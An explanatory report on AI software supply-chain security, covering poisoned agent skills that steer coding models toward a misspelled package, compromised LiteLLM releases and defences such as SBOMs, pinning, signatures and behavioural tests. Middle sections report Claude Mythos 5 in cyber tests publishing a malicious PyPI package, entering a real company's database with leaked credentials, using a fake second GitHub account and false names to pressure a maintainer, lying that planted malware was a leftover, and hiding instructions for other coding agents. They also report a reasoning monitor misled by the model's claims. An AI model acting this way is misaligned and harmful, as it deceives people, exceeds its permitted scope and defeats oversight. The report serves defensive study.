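The optimised passage was much less effective on questions that programmers had asked on Stack Overflow. The percentages for the Qwen models on the first set of tasks are consistent with samples of only about 30 answers, so small differences between those models may be due to chance. On recent Stack Overflow questions, a simpler search over different wordings reached 32% with Phi-4-mini, against 22% for the new method, despite the paper's claim that its method beat the alternatives in every setting.

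Some models resisted a misspelled package name. When the skill openly recommended `requets`, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B never used it, probably because it treated the name as a typo and wrote `requests` instead. With an optimised passage, the model used `requets` in 74% of answers. Passages optimised for one model often worked on others, but they usually had less effect in a longer skill. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 79% in a short skill to 57% in a medium-length one.

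The attack is less stealthy than the paper's summary suggests. For the main results, the researchers switched off the part of their scoring that rewarded stealth and let the passage name the package openly. When they removed or heavily obscured the name, the success rate fell to zero. A careful reader could therefore look for unfamiliar package names in a skill. A simple text search would be less reliable, because splitting the name into pieces barely weakened the attack.

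Liu and colleagues measured what the models wrote, but did not carry the attack through to compromising a computer. They also did not test commercial agents, which use larger models and may ask the user before installing anything. An agent could check that a package exists, but the package would pass that check if an attacker had already registered the name.

### A malicious package from a misconfigured test

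An agent can also publish a malicious package to a public registry itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that its model Claude Mythos 5 had done this during a test of its hacking ability. The model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where the model could search. The internet was in fact available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. As it normally does in such tests, Anthropic had also left out the filters that block cyberattacks in its public products.

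Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name so that the company's simulated computers would install it. To do this, it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. It searched for a phone number it could use to register an email address, tried and failed to get money to pay for a number, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted.

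PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 real systems. In a fuller account from September, Anthropic says it believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware. If so, no ordinary developer ran the package. But one company's scanner exposed its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

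In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the registry was part of the simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

Anthropic had also shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's commands one at a time. These copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that judgment in its written reasoning for only about 1%. Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model mentioned that possibility more often, but its actions did not change significantly. When the text stated that a computer was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by the original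 route, although in 22% of those trials it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no evidence in the model's reasoning that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. These experiments show which information changed the model's actions, but not what, if anything, it believed. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate.

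Anthropic later built a simulation of the incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the 30% may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

### A maintainer who refused malicious code

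The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own tests in late July. AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) covers 122 runs across seven models. The task in each run was to attack a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

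In *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding uses AISI's technical report to describe the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched the internet for words connected with the fictional network and found a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It wrongly concluded that the simulated network would automatically download the project's next release. It then submitted a genuine-looking bug fix to the project that also contained code to download and run another program.

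Unlike the attacker who took over LiteLLM's pipeline and approved changes with stolen tokens, this agent needed a real maintainer's consent. It created a second GitHub account, posed as an independent user who had reviewed the fix, and timed the two accounts' comments to look unrelated. It also sent messages under false names urging the maintainer to accept the change and publish a release.

A GitHub user became suspicious of instructions in a related discussion, ran the code in an isolated container and warned the maintainer. In response, the agent edited its earlier posts and described the malicious code as an accidental leftover from development. The maintainer concluded that the code was malware and closed the proposal.

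AISI's instructions may have contributed to the agents' unsanctioned actions. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt mistakenly put the intended first target off limits, so the task seemed to have no permitted solution. AISI points out that agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the information they needed, but it had not told them which uses of the internet were forbidden. AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and that its analysis so far has given mixed results.

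AISI reports no resulting harm and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Outsiders can't easily check these findings, because AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, declined interview requests. Its figures don't show how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, where the filters would normally be on and few users would ask an agent to attack a network.

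### Agents as reviewers

The skills that let an agent attack software can also help it find weaknesses. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used Anthropic's Mythos to find and fix more than 270 of them. This is good evidence that a model can find mistakes in a large program that many people have already examined. But someone who plants malicious code tries to make it look harmless, and the AI auditors in Redwood Research's experiment often missed planted flaws.

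Liu and colleagues tested whether existing tools could detect their altered skills. Three tools that search for suspicious patterns gave at most a low-severity warning. Of four that judge the text with language models or other machine learning, only Snyk's flagged the skills, and it flagged all five. SandyClaw, which runs a skill in an isolated environment and records what happens, also flagged all five. The comparison included no harmless skills, so it doesn't show how often either tool raises false alarms.

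The researchers then used the tools' objections to rewrite one skill. Snyk's tool no longer reported a problem, and SandyClaw lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The rewritten skill still made the model use the package in about 66% of answers, down from 90%.

An AI reviewer can also be misled by the explanation that comes with an action. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the July incidents. Those that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's repeated statements persuaded it that the environment was simulated. A reviewer that sees the uploaded code without the agent's explanation would avoid this mistake.

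None of these tests measures how well an agent distinguishes malicious packages from ordinary ones in a registry. False alarms matter especially there because malicious packages are rare. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious, and a reviewer catches 90% of malicious releases but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For every malicious release it catches, people would have to examine about 110 harmless ones.

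### Effects on other AI systems

In demonstrations by Pillar Security and by Liu and colleagues, instruction files changed what AI systems produced, but neither demonstration involved a real victim. The Mythos 5 package reached real systems and collected credentials from them. Anthropic reports no resulting change in another AI system's behaviour.

According to Gooding, the agent in AISI's most serious run tried to influence other AI systems by hiding instructions for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor in a comment on GitHub. People viewing the page couldn't see the comment, but a coding agent that retrieved the page's underlying text could. The instructions were to download and run a script. Gooding doesn't mention any agent doing so.

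Some of AISI's test agents affected what others in the same evaluation did. One Mythos 5 run left a GitHub access token in a public file. Agents in separate runs, which were supposed to work independently, found the token and took control of the account. They also left instructions for one another in a shared repository.

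## Checking what changed and where it came from

When an AI agent or a person with a stolen token publishes an altered package, organisations that use the software need to know whether they installed it and where its files came from. LiteLLM's malicious version 1.107.0 would have passed some of the available checks. The official source tag was clean and LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed the release, but the installed package contained startup files that were not in the source.

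### Listing every component

An auditor starts with a list of what is running. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable version of this list that gives each component's name, version and supplier, and often its hash. A company with a current SBOM for every machine could have searched them all for LiteLLM 1.107.0 within minutes, including machines where another package had installed it as a dependency.

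The list has to describe what actually ran. MeNow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* notes that a deployment file requesting the image tagged `latest` does not show which image started. That tag pointed to a malicious image for about two and a half hours, so an investigator needs the image's exact identifier and its launch time. LiteLLM published the hashes of the affected images so that users could check their own images against them.

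An AI system's software bill of materials (SBOM) should also list its weights, chat template, generation settings, datasets, compiler and workflow files. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024 respectively. Publishing an SBOM is still voluntary for most model developers. Models on Hugging Face more often come with a model card, a written description that rarely lists the software used in training.

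In 2025 the German and Italian cybersecurity agencies published a G7 paper on what an SBOM for AI should contain. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to keep an SBOM from December 2027, but the SBOM only has to cover top-level dependencies. It could meet that minimum and still omit LiteLLM if a plug-in had installed it.

Tools can generate most of an SBOM automatically, so the main work is keeping it current and adding the configuration files the tools tend to miss. An SBOM lists the components present but doesn't show whether they are safe. For example, one that lists packages by name and version would include LiteLLM 1.107.0 but not the three files the attacker had added to it.

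### Pinning versions, commits and hashes

The auditor then looks for components that can change without anyone editing the project. If a lockfile contains hashes, the installer can refuse any package whose contents differ from those the developer locked. But the locked package may itself be malicious. A developer who updated a lockfile at noon UTC on 21 October, the day of the second LiteLLM attack, could have recorded the hash of the malicious version 1.107.0, and the installer would then have accepted it.

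Pins also need to cover the tools that build and test the software. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains how the altered Trivy scanner reached LiteLLM in March. A script in the pipeline ran `apt-get install trivy`, which fetches the newest version from the supplier's package repository. That version was the attackers' release, 0.69.4. This fits the founders' statement that the pipeline did not run on GitHub Actions. Pinning GitHub tags would not have protected this script, which needed a fixed package version and a checksum.

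Developers rarely pin the models they download. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel searched the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's `transformers` library. Their program looked for commands that download models, tokenizers, datasets or other files, and checked whether each one specified a full commit hash. It counted a command as unsafe if it specified a branch such as `main`, a version tag or nothing. By this measure, 1,618 repositories (97%) were unsafe, 48 were partly safe and two were safe.

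Hinds and Kammel published the survey themselves, without peer review or a date. They give no error rate for their program, which could miss a hash stored in a separate settings file. Some of the 15,320 files they flagged may be tests or examples, or may load models that the same organisation controls. The survey is good evidence that public code seldom pins models, but it doesn't show what share of deployed systems an attacker could reach, or that anyone has swapped a model this way. Hinds and Kammel released their scanning code and added a similar check to Bandit, a security scanner for Python.

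Pinning a model to a commit hash on Hugging Face fixes the version of every file in its repository, so later edits to the chat template or `generation_config.json` don't affect the user. The user still relies on Hugging Face to return the right files, unless they check the files' hashes. They also stop receiving corrections to those files until someone changes the pin.

### Scanning workflow files

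Workflow scanners look for unpinned components and other weaknesses without running the workflow. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) compares nine of them on 2,722 workflows from nine large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. It groups the scanners' 83 rules under ten weaknesses, such as excessive permissions, exposed secrets and commands that include untrusted text. The Ultralytics attackers exploited the last of these by putting commands in a branch name.

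The scanner zizmor has rules for all ten weaknesses, poutine for seven, and actionlint and scorecard for five each. Semgrep covers two, and the other four scanners cover one each. Zizmor reported nothing for three of the ten, although other tools found examples of each in the same files.

The tools disagreed even about whether a component was pinned. The table shows how many unpinned components each tool reported across all the workflows, and its precision and recall on 54 workflows that the researchers checked by hand. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that were correct, and recall is the share of real weaknesses that it found.

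| Scanner | Unpinned components reported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| zizmor | 2,003 | 100% | 14% |
| frizbee | 8,020 | 100% | 73% |
| pinny | 9,811 | 99% | 87% |
| scharf | 10,202 | 99% | 90% |
| scorecard | 11,347 | 89% | 98% |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Frizbee ignores components that follow a project's main branch, which is odd because that branch can change at any time. Scharf also reads lines the developer has disabled, and scorecard counts packages the workflow installs. Even by frizbee's narrow count, 60% of these companies' workflows contained at least one unpinned component. In March 2025, attackers altered `tj-actions/changed-files`, a popular workflow component, and the change reached tens of thousands of workflows that had not pinned it.

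For other types of weakness, a developer has to choose between missed problems and false alarms. For every 100 real weaknesses of the seven types that both scanners cover, zizmor would find 59 and raise about 200 false alarms (59% recall, 23% precision), while poutine would find 11 and raise about eight (11% recall, 57% precision). These estimates are rough because the hand-checked sample contained only 71 such weaknesses. Fares and colleagues also compared the number of reports in each workflow with the number of real weaknesses, so a wrong report could apparently cancel out a missed one. They used scanner versions from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

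None of the nine tools was designed to catch the edit that redirected LiteLLM's release workflow in October. Downloading code from a repository is a normal step, and a scanner can't identify `Berri-AI` as the wrong organisation unless someone gives it a list of approved ones. A tool that reads only GitHub workflow files would have missed the unpinned command in March, which was in a script on CircleCI.

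### Delaying upgrades without delaying fixes

Another precaution is to ignore new releases for a few days. The Python tool uv can exclude packages uploaded after a chosen date, and GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes upgrades automatically, has a "cooldown" setting that delays those proposals. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM releases within two hours in both attacks, so a one-day delay would have kept them out.

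A delay helps only if somebody finds the problem before it ends. The backdoored XZ Utils release 5.6.0 was public for about five weeks before anyone found the backdoor, and the averaging error in `transformers` lasted for years. Trend Micro's *your ai stack just handed over your root keys* argues that luck exposed the March malware, because better-written code would not have crashed anyone's machine. If every user waited, there would be fewer victims to notice such crashes. But security companies that scan new packages don't depend on victims, and several detected the October attack within minutes.

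A delay handles ordinary faults less well. LiteLLM released version 1.91.0, which broke prompt caching, on 4 July and the repaired version, 1.91.2, on 10 July. With a seven-day delay, an installer that always chose the newest permitted version could have installed a faulty version from 11 July and could not have installed the repaired one until 17 July. The delay would have postponed the overspending until after the fix was released. To prevent this, someone has to read the reports that arrive during the delay and block the faulty version.

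A team that freezes a version to avoid malicious releases also misses security fixes. According to LiteLLM, every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in the code that checks access keys. The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input. Version 1.83.7 fixed it. If a team had responded to the March attack by staying on the version just before the malicious ones, its gateway would have avoided the March malware but remained open to SQL injection.

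A team can reduce the conflict by treating security fixes separately. Dependabot's cooldown delays routine upgrades but not security updates, which Dependabot proposes when an advisory database lists a flaw in the installed version. An exemption like this should rely on a source the package's publisher doesn't control, because an attacker who can publish a release can also describe it as an urgent fix.

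Maintainers can help by backporting, which means adding a fix to older versions so that users can get it without other changes. LiteLLM did this in 2026 for a flaw that could, under certain conditions, let strangers reach a gateway's management functions without logging in. Backporting takes time, and maintainers can miss a fix. Kerry Lu of LiteLLM (2026) describes a memory fault that the company fixed on 3 September. The fix was missing from version 1.100.0, which LiteLLM labelled stable two days later. One customer's servers repeatedly ran out of memory until LiteLLM released version 1.100.1 on 9 September.

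### Deciding whether a library defect matters

A team can postpone an upgrade more easily if it knows that the defect being fixed doesn't affect its program. *DepRadar* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant to determine this. A language model reads the discussion of a fix and the changed code, then works out which settings and function calls trigger the defect. The tool searches the user's program for those conditions, and a language model judges whether the program meets them. Ordinary code then checks that the settings and calls cited in the answer appear in the program, because language models sometimes invent them.

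One of the defects was a wrong default for a scaling factor in `transformers`. It affected only programs that ran on Huawei's Ascend chips, turned on a particular fast routine and left the factor unset. OpenEMMA, an open-source driving project, met these conditions without its developers knowing. The defect caused no error message, so nothing in the program's output would have alerted them.

In a test on 157 changes to `transformers` that looked like bug fixes, DepRadar recognised 122 of the 123 real fixes but wrongly included 13 harmless changes, mostly repairs to test code. It was less accurate at describing the exact trigger conditions, and expert reviewers rated only 50% of those descriptions fully accurate.

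The researchers then tested whether DepRadar could identify affected programs, using 122 pairs that each matched a defect with a program that might trigger it. DepRadar found 61 of the 68 affected programs and wrongly flagged 15 of the 54 unaffected ones, for a precision of 80% and a recall of 90%. They ran 50 of the correctly flagged cases with the faulty library and saw the expected fault each time.

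Precision would probably be much lower in everyday use. More than half of the programs in the test were affected, because the researchers had looked for programs that used the relevant functions. If 5% of a company's programs were affected and DepRadar made errors at the same rates, about one warning in seven would be correct. Checking those warnings might still be worthwhile, since each analysis took about a minute and the whole evaluation cost roughly $0.50 in model fees.

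DepRadar did less well on Megatron, NVIDIA's library for training large models, whose changes come with little discussion. It identified 12 of 17 defects that affected MindSpeed, a training toolkit built on Megatron, but also raised eight false alarms. MindSpeed's developers confirmed the 12 and considered four of them high-risk. One defect scaled gradients incorrectly when several chips shared the work on a long text. The developers copied the fix for it into their own code because upgrading Megatron would have caused compatibility problems.

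The tool needs a published fix, so it can't find an unknown fault or a malicious release. It also reads only the program's code, so it can miss defects that depend on hardware or settings the code doesn't specify.

### Comparing the package with its source

An auditor can look for malicious additions by comparing a published package with the source code tagged for the same version in the official repository. Python packages usually come as wheels, which are ZIP archives, so the auditor can unpack one without installing it. This prevents any startup file in the package from running.

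For version 1.107.0, this comparison would have revealed the attack. TecnoAndroid reports that the attacker did not change the application's code but added three files, `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py`. A gateway has no obvious reason to install Python startup files, so these names would stand out even in a long list. In March, the missing source release was a warning, because the auditor would have had no official tag to compare with versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

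A reviewer who read only the source would have missed both attacks. But comparing the package with its source doesn't show that the source is harmless, because the two will also match if an attacker gets malicious code into the official repository. The comparison also can't reveal a mistake like the averaging error in `transformers`, which was in the official source from the start.

Binary files, such as images, compressed archives and compiled programs, are especially hard to review because reviewers can't read them as text. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a change to such a file produces no readable comparison. The XZ Utils attacker hid part of the backdoor in binary test files. The paper's framework scores a project's risk partly by the number and location of its binary files, and also by how carefully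 maintainers review changes and how easily a newcomer can gain control. When the researchers applied it to 66 important packages in Debian, a Linux distribution, weaknesses in review and control were the most common problem. A high score suggests where to look but is not evidence of a backdoor.

For a package written entirely in Python, the comparison takes minutes and needs no special equipment. Someone still has to examine the differences, because packages can contain harmless files that are not in the source, such as one containing a generated version number. Compiled code is much harder to check, because the package contains machine instructions while the repository contains the source code they were compiled from. Help Net Security reports that version 1.107.0 came in seven builds for different operating systems. Packages built separately for each system often include compiled code.

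### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature answers a different question from a source comparison. The publisher computes a hash of the package *p* and uses a private key to turn it into a signature *σ*. Anyone with the matching public key *K* can then check whether

Verify(*K*, H(*p*), *σ*) = true

where H is the hash function. If the equation holds, someone who could use the private key signed exactly these bytes. To show that the package came from the right source, an auditor would have to establish that

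H(*p*) = H(*B*(*s*))

where *s* is the official source code and *B* is the build process. The first equation can hold when the second does not. In October the signature was valid and the official source was clean, but the package had not come from that source.

A provenance record is a signed statement of which source and which build process produced a package. After the March attack, LiteLLM (2026) planned to add such records in a standard format called SLSA, so that users could verify where a release came from. But a program that only checked for a valid record could have accepted the malicious container image, whose record listed the hyphenated `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the correct repository. To catch this, the user has to know the correct repository in advance and write it into the check.

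It is less clear whether the seven PyPI files had attestations, which are signed statements that link an uploaded file to the workflow that published it. PyPI has accepted attestations since late 2024, and GitHub's standard publishing component creates them by default for projects that use trusted publishing, as LiteLLM did. But LiteLLM could have used another tool or switched attestations off. Any attestations should still be in the public log of Sigstore, the signing system that PyPI uses, where an investigator could look them up by the files' hashes.

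An attestation might not have exposed the attack, because it normally identifies the repository where the workflow ran, and this workflow ran in LiteLLM's genuine release repository. The false name appeared only when a step downloaded code from elsewhere. Outsiders could not have found that step by reading the altered workflow, because the release repository was private. Docker's build software can record where downloaded code came from, which may explain why the container's record revealed more.

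Signatures are easy to create, but users need a reliable way to learn which key to trust. After LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key in October, it took a week to publish the new key's fingerprint and announce that GitHub showed the commit containing the key as verified. During that week, users had less evidence that the new key came from LiteLLM. Keyless signing avoids this problem but requires users to specify which workflow identity to accept. `pip` does not normally check PyPI's attestations during installation, so they protect only users who set up a check themselves.

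The same methods work for models. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool developed with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so it can cover the chat template and settings as well as the weights. A valid signature, like a matching hash, doesn't show that the developer's own files are harmless. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but Hugging Face does not require signatures, and many open models have none. In May 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand advised organisations to sign the data they use for AI and record where it came from.

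### Rebuilding from source

The strongest evidence that a package matches its source comes from someone else building it again. A reproducible build always produces the same bytes from the same source and build instructions. If an independent builder gets the same hash as the publisher, an attacker would have had to compromise both builders in the same way to add something during the build.

An independent builder who started from the official tag for LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have produced a package without the three startup files. Its hash would have differed from the published package's, and comparing the two archives would have shown why. The builder would have needed to get the repository's address from a trusted source, because using the address in the hijacked workflow would have rebuilt the malware.

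Harmless differences often prevent an exact match. An archive may store the time of the build or list its files in a different order, and two versions of a compiler can produce different instructions from the same code. Developers have to remove these variations or record them so that others can reproduce them. Google's OSS Rebuild, announced in 2025, automatically rebuilds packages from PyPI and other registries. It ignores some harmless differences, such as timestamps, when it compares the results. An exact match is better evidence, but this approach can cover many projects whose maintainers have never tried to make their builds reproducible.

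Rebuilding a small Python library takes seconds, while rebuilding PyTorch can take hours and requires specialised compilers for graphics chips. Matching builds don't prove that the software is safe, because two builders who use the same faulty compiler will reproduce its errors.

Outsiders can rarely rebuild a large model to check it. The developer may not publish the training data, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the training. Even if they had the data and the money, a second training run would normally produce different weights, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering.

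## Checking what the system does

Finding a mistake that was already in the official source, such as the averaging error in `transformers`, requires running the software and examining its results. A behavioural test compares a system's outputs before and after a change. The tester doesn't need to know what changed, so the same test can catch a fault in a library, a compiler or a settings file. But the test covers only the situations the tester tries.

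### Comparing two versions

Suppose a team wants to upgrade its serving engine. It first runs a fixed set of inputs through the current version and saves the answers. It also saves anything that might explain a difference later, such as the exact text the chat template produced, the sampling settings, the software versions and the type of chip. Then it upgrades the engine, changes nothing else and runs the same inputs again.

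Test inputs need to resemble real use. LiteLLM's single requests could not expose a fault that affected only longer conversations, and texts of equal length would have hidden the averaging error. The same problem occurs with hardware. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) finds that many graphics chips that silently produce wrong numbers pass general stress tests but fail on particular training data. ByteDance therefore uses a tool that repeats the exact training job and data that led to a failure. The tool has dealt with 40 such incidents.

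Upgrades often contain several changes. Version 0.8.0 of vLLM, for example, changed the default sampling settings and the default random seed. A team can test the new code alone by first restoring the old defaults, and then adopt the new ones one at a time. If the code is at fault, the team can test the version halfway through the release's commits, then halfway through the half that contains the fault, and so on until it finds the commit responsible. For the 523 commits in that release, this would take at most ten tests.

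Comparing saved token probabilities can reveal a change that leaves the answers the same. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 92% to 60%, a system running at temperature zero still answers "Paris". The comparison requires both versions to define the probabilities the same way, and vLLM has changed its definition in an upgrade before.

The team should decide in advance how large a difference would stop the upgrade, because it is easy to dismiss an unwelcome result as noise afterwards. Running the old version against itself a few times shows how much results normally vary. If a team checks 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team should therefore pick one main measure or set a stricter threshold for each.

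### Why identical requests get different answers

These comparisons are complicated because a system can give different answers to the same request. The answers vary even with the temperature set to zero, which should make them identical.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that the unpredictable order in which a graphics chip's many cores finish rarely affects the sums a language model computes to produce an answer. The usual explanation for varying results, that the chip adds numbers in a different order each time and so rounds them differently, is therefore mostly wrong. When the company's researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip, every result was identical.

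The main cause is that the server processes more requests together when it is busy. With a large batch, each core can do a whole addition by itself, but with a small one that would leave some cores idle, so the program splits a long addition among several cores and combines their partial sums. Grouping the numbers differently changes how the total rounds. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores on a quiet server and a busy one, and the user can't control the load.

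To measure the effect, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so a test that graded the facts would have missed the difference. Comparing the text would have flagged a change even though the system had not changed.

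*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips, as well as batch size, change answers. The effect was especially strong in models that reason at length, because a small rounding difference near the start can change the chain of thought and sometimes the final answer.

Thinking Machines' solution is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change also slowed a test job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42, although the researchers had done little to optimise their code.

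If inference is repeatable, a team that edits only a gateway can require identical output, and even one changed token is worth investigating. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, Thinking Machines made the program that generated answers and the program that trained the model agree exactly. The measured difference between them stayed at zero throughout, so any mismatch would have been obvious. Exact comparison is less useful when an upgrade affects arithmetic. A new chip or a new version of PyTorch can round differently without being faulty, so the team has to judge whether the differences matter.

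### How many test items are enough

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly before an upgrade and 88% after it. A team wants to detect this fall with 5% significance (a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none) and 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real). If it tests each version on a separate random sample of questions, the number needed for each is

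*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. Smaller falls need many more questions because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% takes about 14,700 questions per version. Detecting a fall of 0.8 percentage points, the most that Claude's routing fault could have caused at first, takes about 23,000.

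Testing both versions on the same questions usually reduces the number. Some questions are hard for both versions and many are easy for both, and these reveal nothing about the upgrade. Only the questions on which the result changes matter. If *d* is the share of questions whose result changes in either direction, the team needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × *d* / 0.02²

| Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Questions needed |
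|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 390 |
| 3% | 1% | 780 |
| 6% | 4% | 2,000 |
| 10.8% | 8.8% | 3,800 |

Accuracy falls by two percentage points in every row. In the last row, the two versions' results are unrelated, so testing both on the same questions doesn't reduce the number of questions needed. Random variation between runs moves a test closer to that case because it turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Repeatable inference removes this variation, so the team can detect the same fall with fewer questions.

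A backdoor is harder to find by random testing. If its trigger appears in one request per million, the chance that *n* random requests all lack it is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% only when *n* reaches about three million. Even then, the trigger will probably have appeared only a few times, and somebody still has to recognise those answers as wrong, because so few errors would barely change average accuracy.

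Three million requests would be enough only if the test requests contained the trigger as often as real ones do. If the trigger is a specially designed pixel pattern, random pictures will almost never contain it. A busy service may process three million requests in a day, but its operators don't know the right answers to them.

Random sampling works well for finding faults that affect many requests, but it is likely to miss rare triggers. Even if 3,800 random requests reveal no faults, a behaviour could still occur in up to about one request in 1,270. Reading the template or comparing the package with its source is usually a more practical way to find a hidden condition.

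### Testing a model behind someone else's service

Customers of a hosted model can't inspect its weights or serving engine, but they can compare its answers with reference answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that needs only these two sets of answers. The reference answers can come from a copy of the model that the tester runs, or from the same service at an earlier date.

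The test sends the same prompts to both systems several times at temperature 1 and counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. Let *A* be the average share of matching positions. The test calculates

*A*(reference, reference) + *A*(service, service) − 2*A*(reference, service)

If two answers from the reference match in 20% of positions, two from the service also match in 20%, and one from each match in 15%, the result is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.10. The result should be close to zero if both systems produce answers in the same way. To see how large a result chance alone could produce, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate the result each time.

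Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered, using 25 unfinished Wikipedia passages and sampling an average of ten completions per passage, each up to 50 tokens long. At a 5% significance level, the test detected quantized models and models with a hidden watermark in their text with a median power of 77.4%. Its power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

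The researchers then tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged 11. Their threshold was strict enough that chance would explain less than one of these. Perplexity failed with all four models and Amazon with three. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and says the company learned of the results only on publication.

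A service that the test flags does not necessarily give worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the size of the difference was only moderately related to the gap in accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on unofficial resellers of well-known models and notes that a pass does not certify a service. The test covers only the prompts the tester chose.

### Tracking token probabilities

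Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These contain more information than the chosen token alone, so a much shorter test can suffice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. They repeat this several times in each of two periods and average each token's log probability within each period. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two periods' averages. Randomly shuffling replies between the periods shows how much difference to expect by chance.

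To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. The table gives results for their method, Model Equality Testing and a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen altered model looks more different from the original than an unaltered one does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

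| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges for the first two scores overlap, so the new method's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is cost. But it was much better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while Model Equality Testing did so only when half were removed. The new method could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though all three methods had trouble detecting LoRA adapters, which change a model much less.

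Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They counted only large shifts, where the average difference exceeded 1.0 (token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7) and was far outside the service's normal variation. No provider confirmed a specific change. Two didn't reply, and two declined to share details, although one of those said it makes changes regularly.

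The method can't identify what changed. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same but the text of the tokens changed, which suggests a harmless edit to the tokenizer. The method also misses changes that affect only later parts of an answer. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned token probabilities. A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompt and answer it with the original model.

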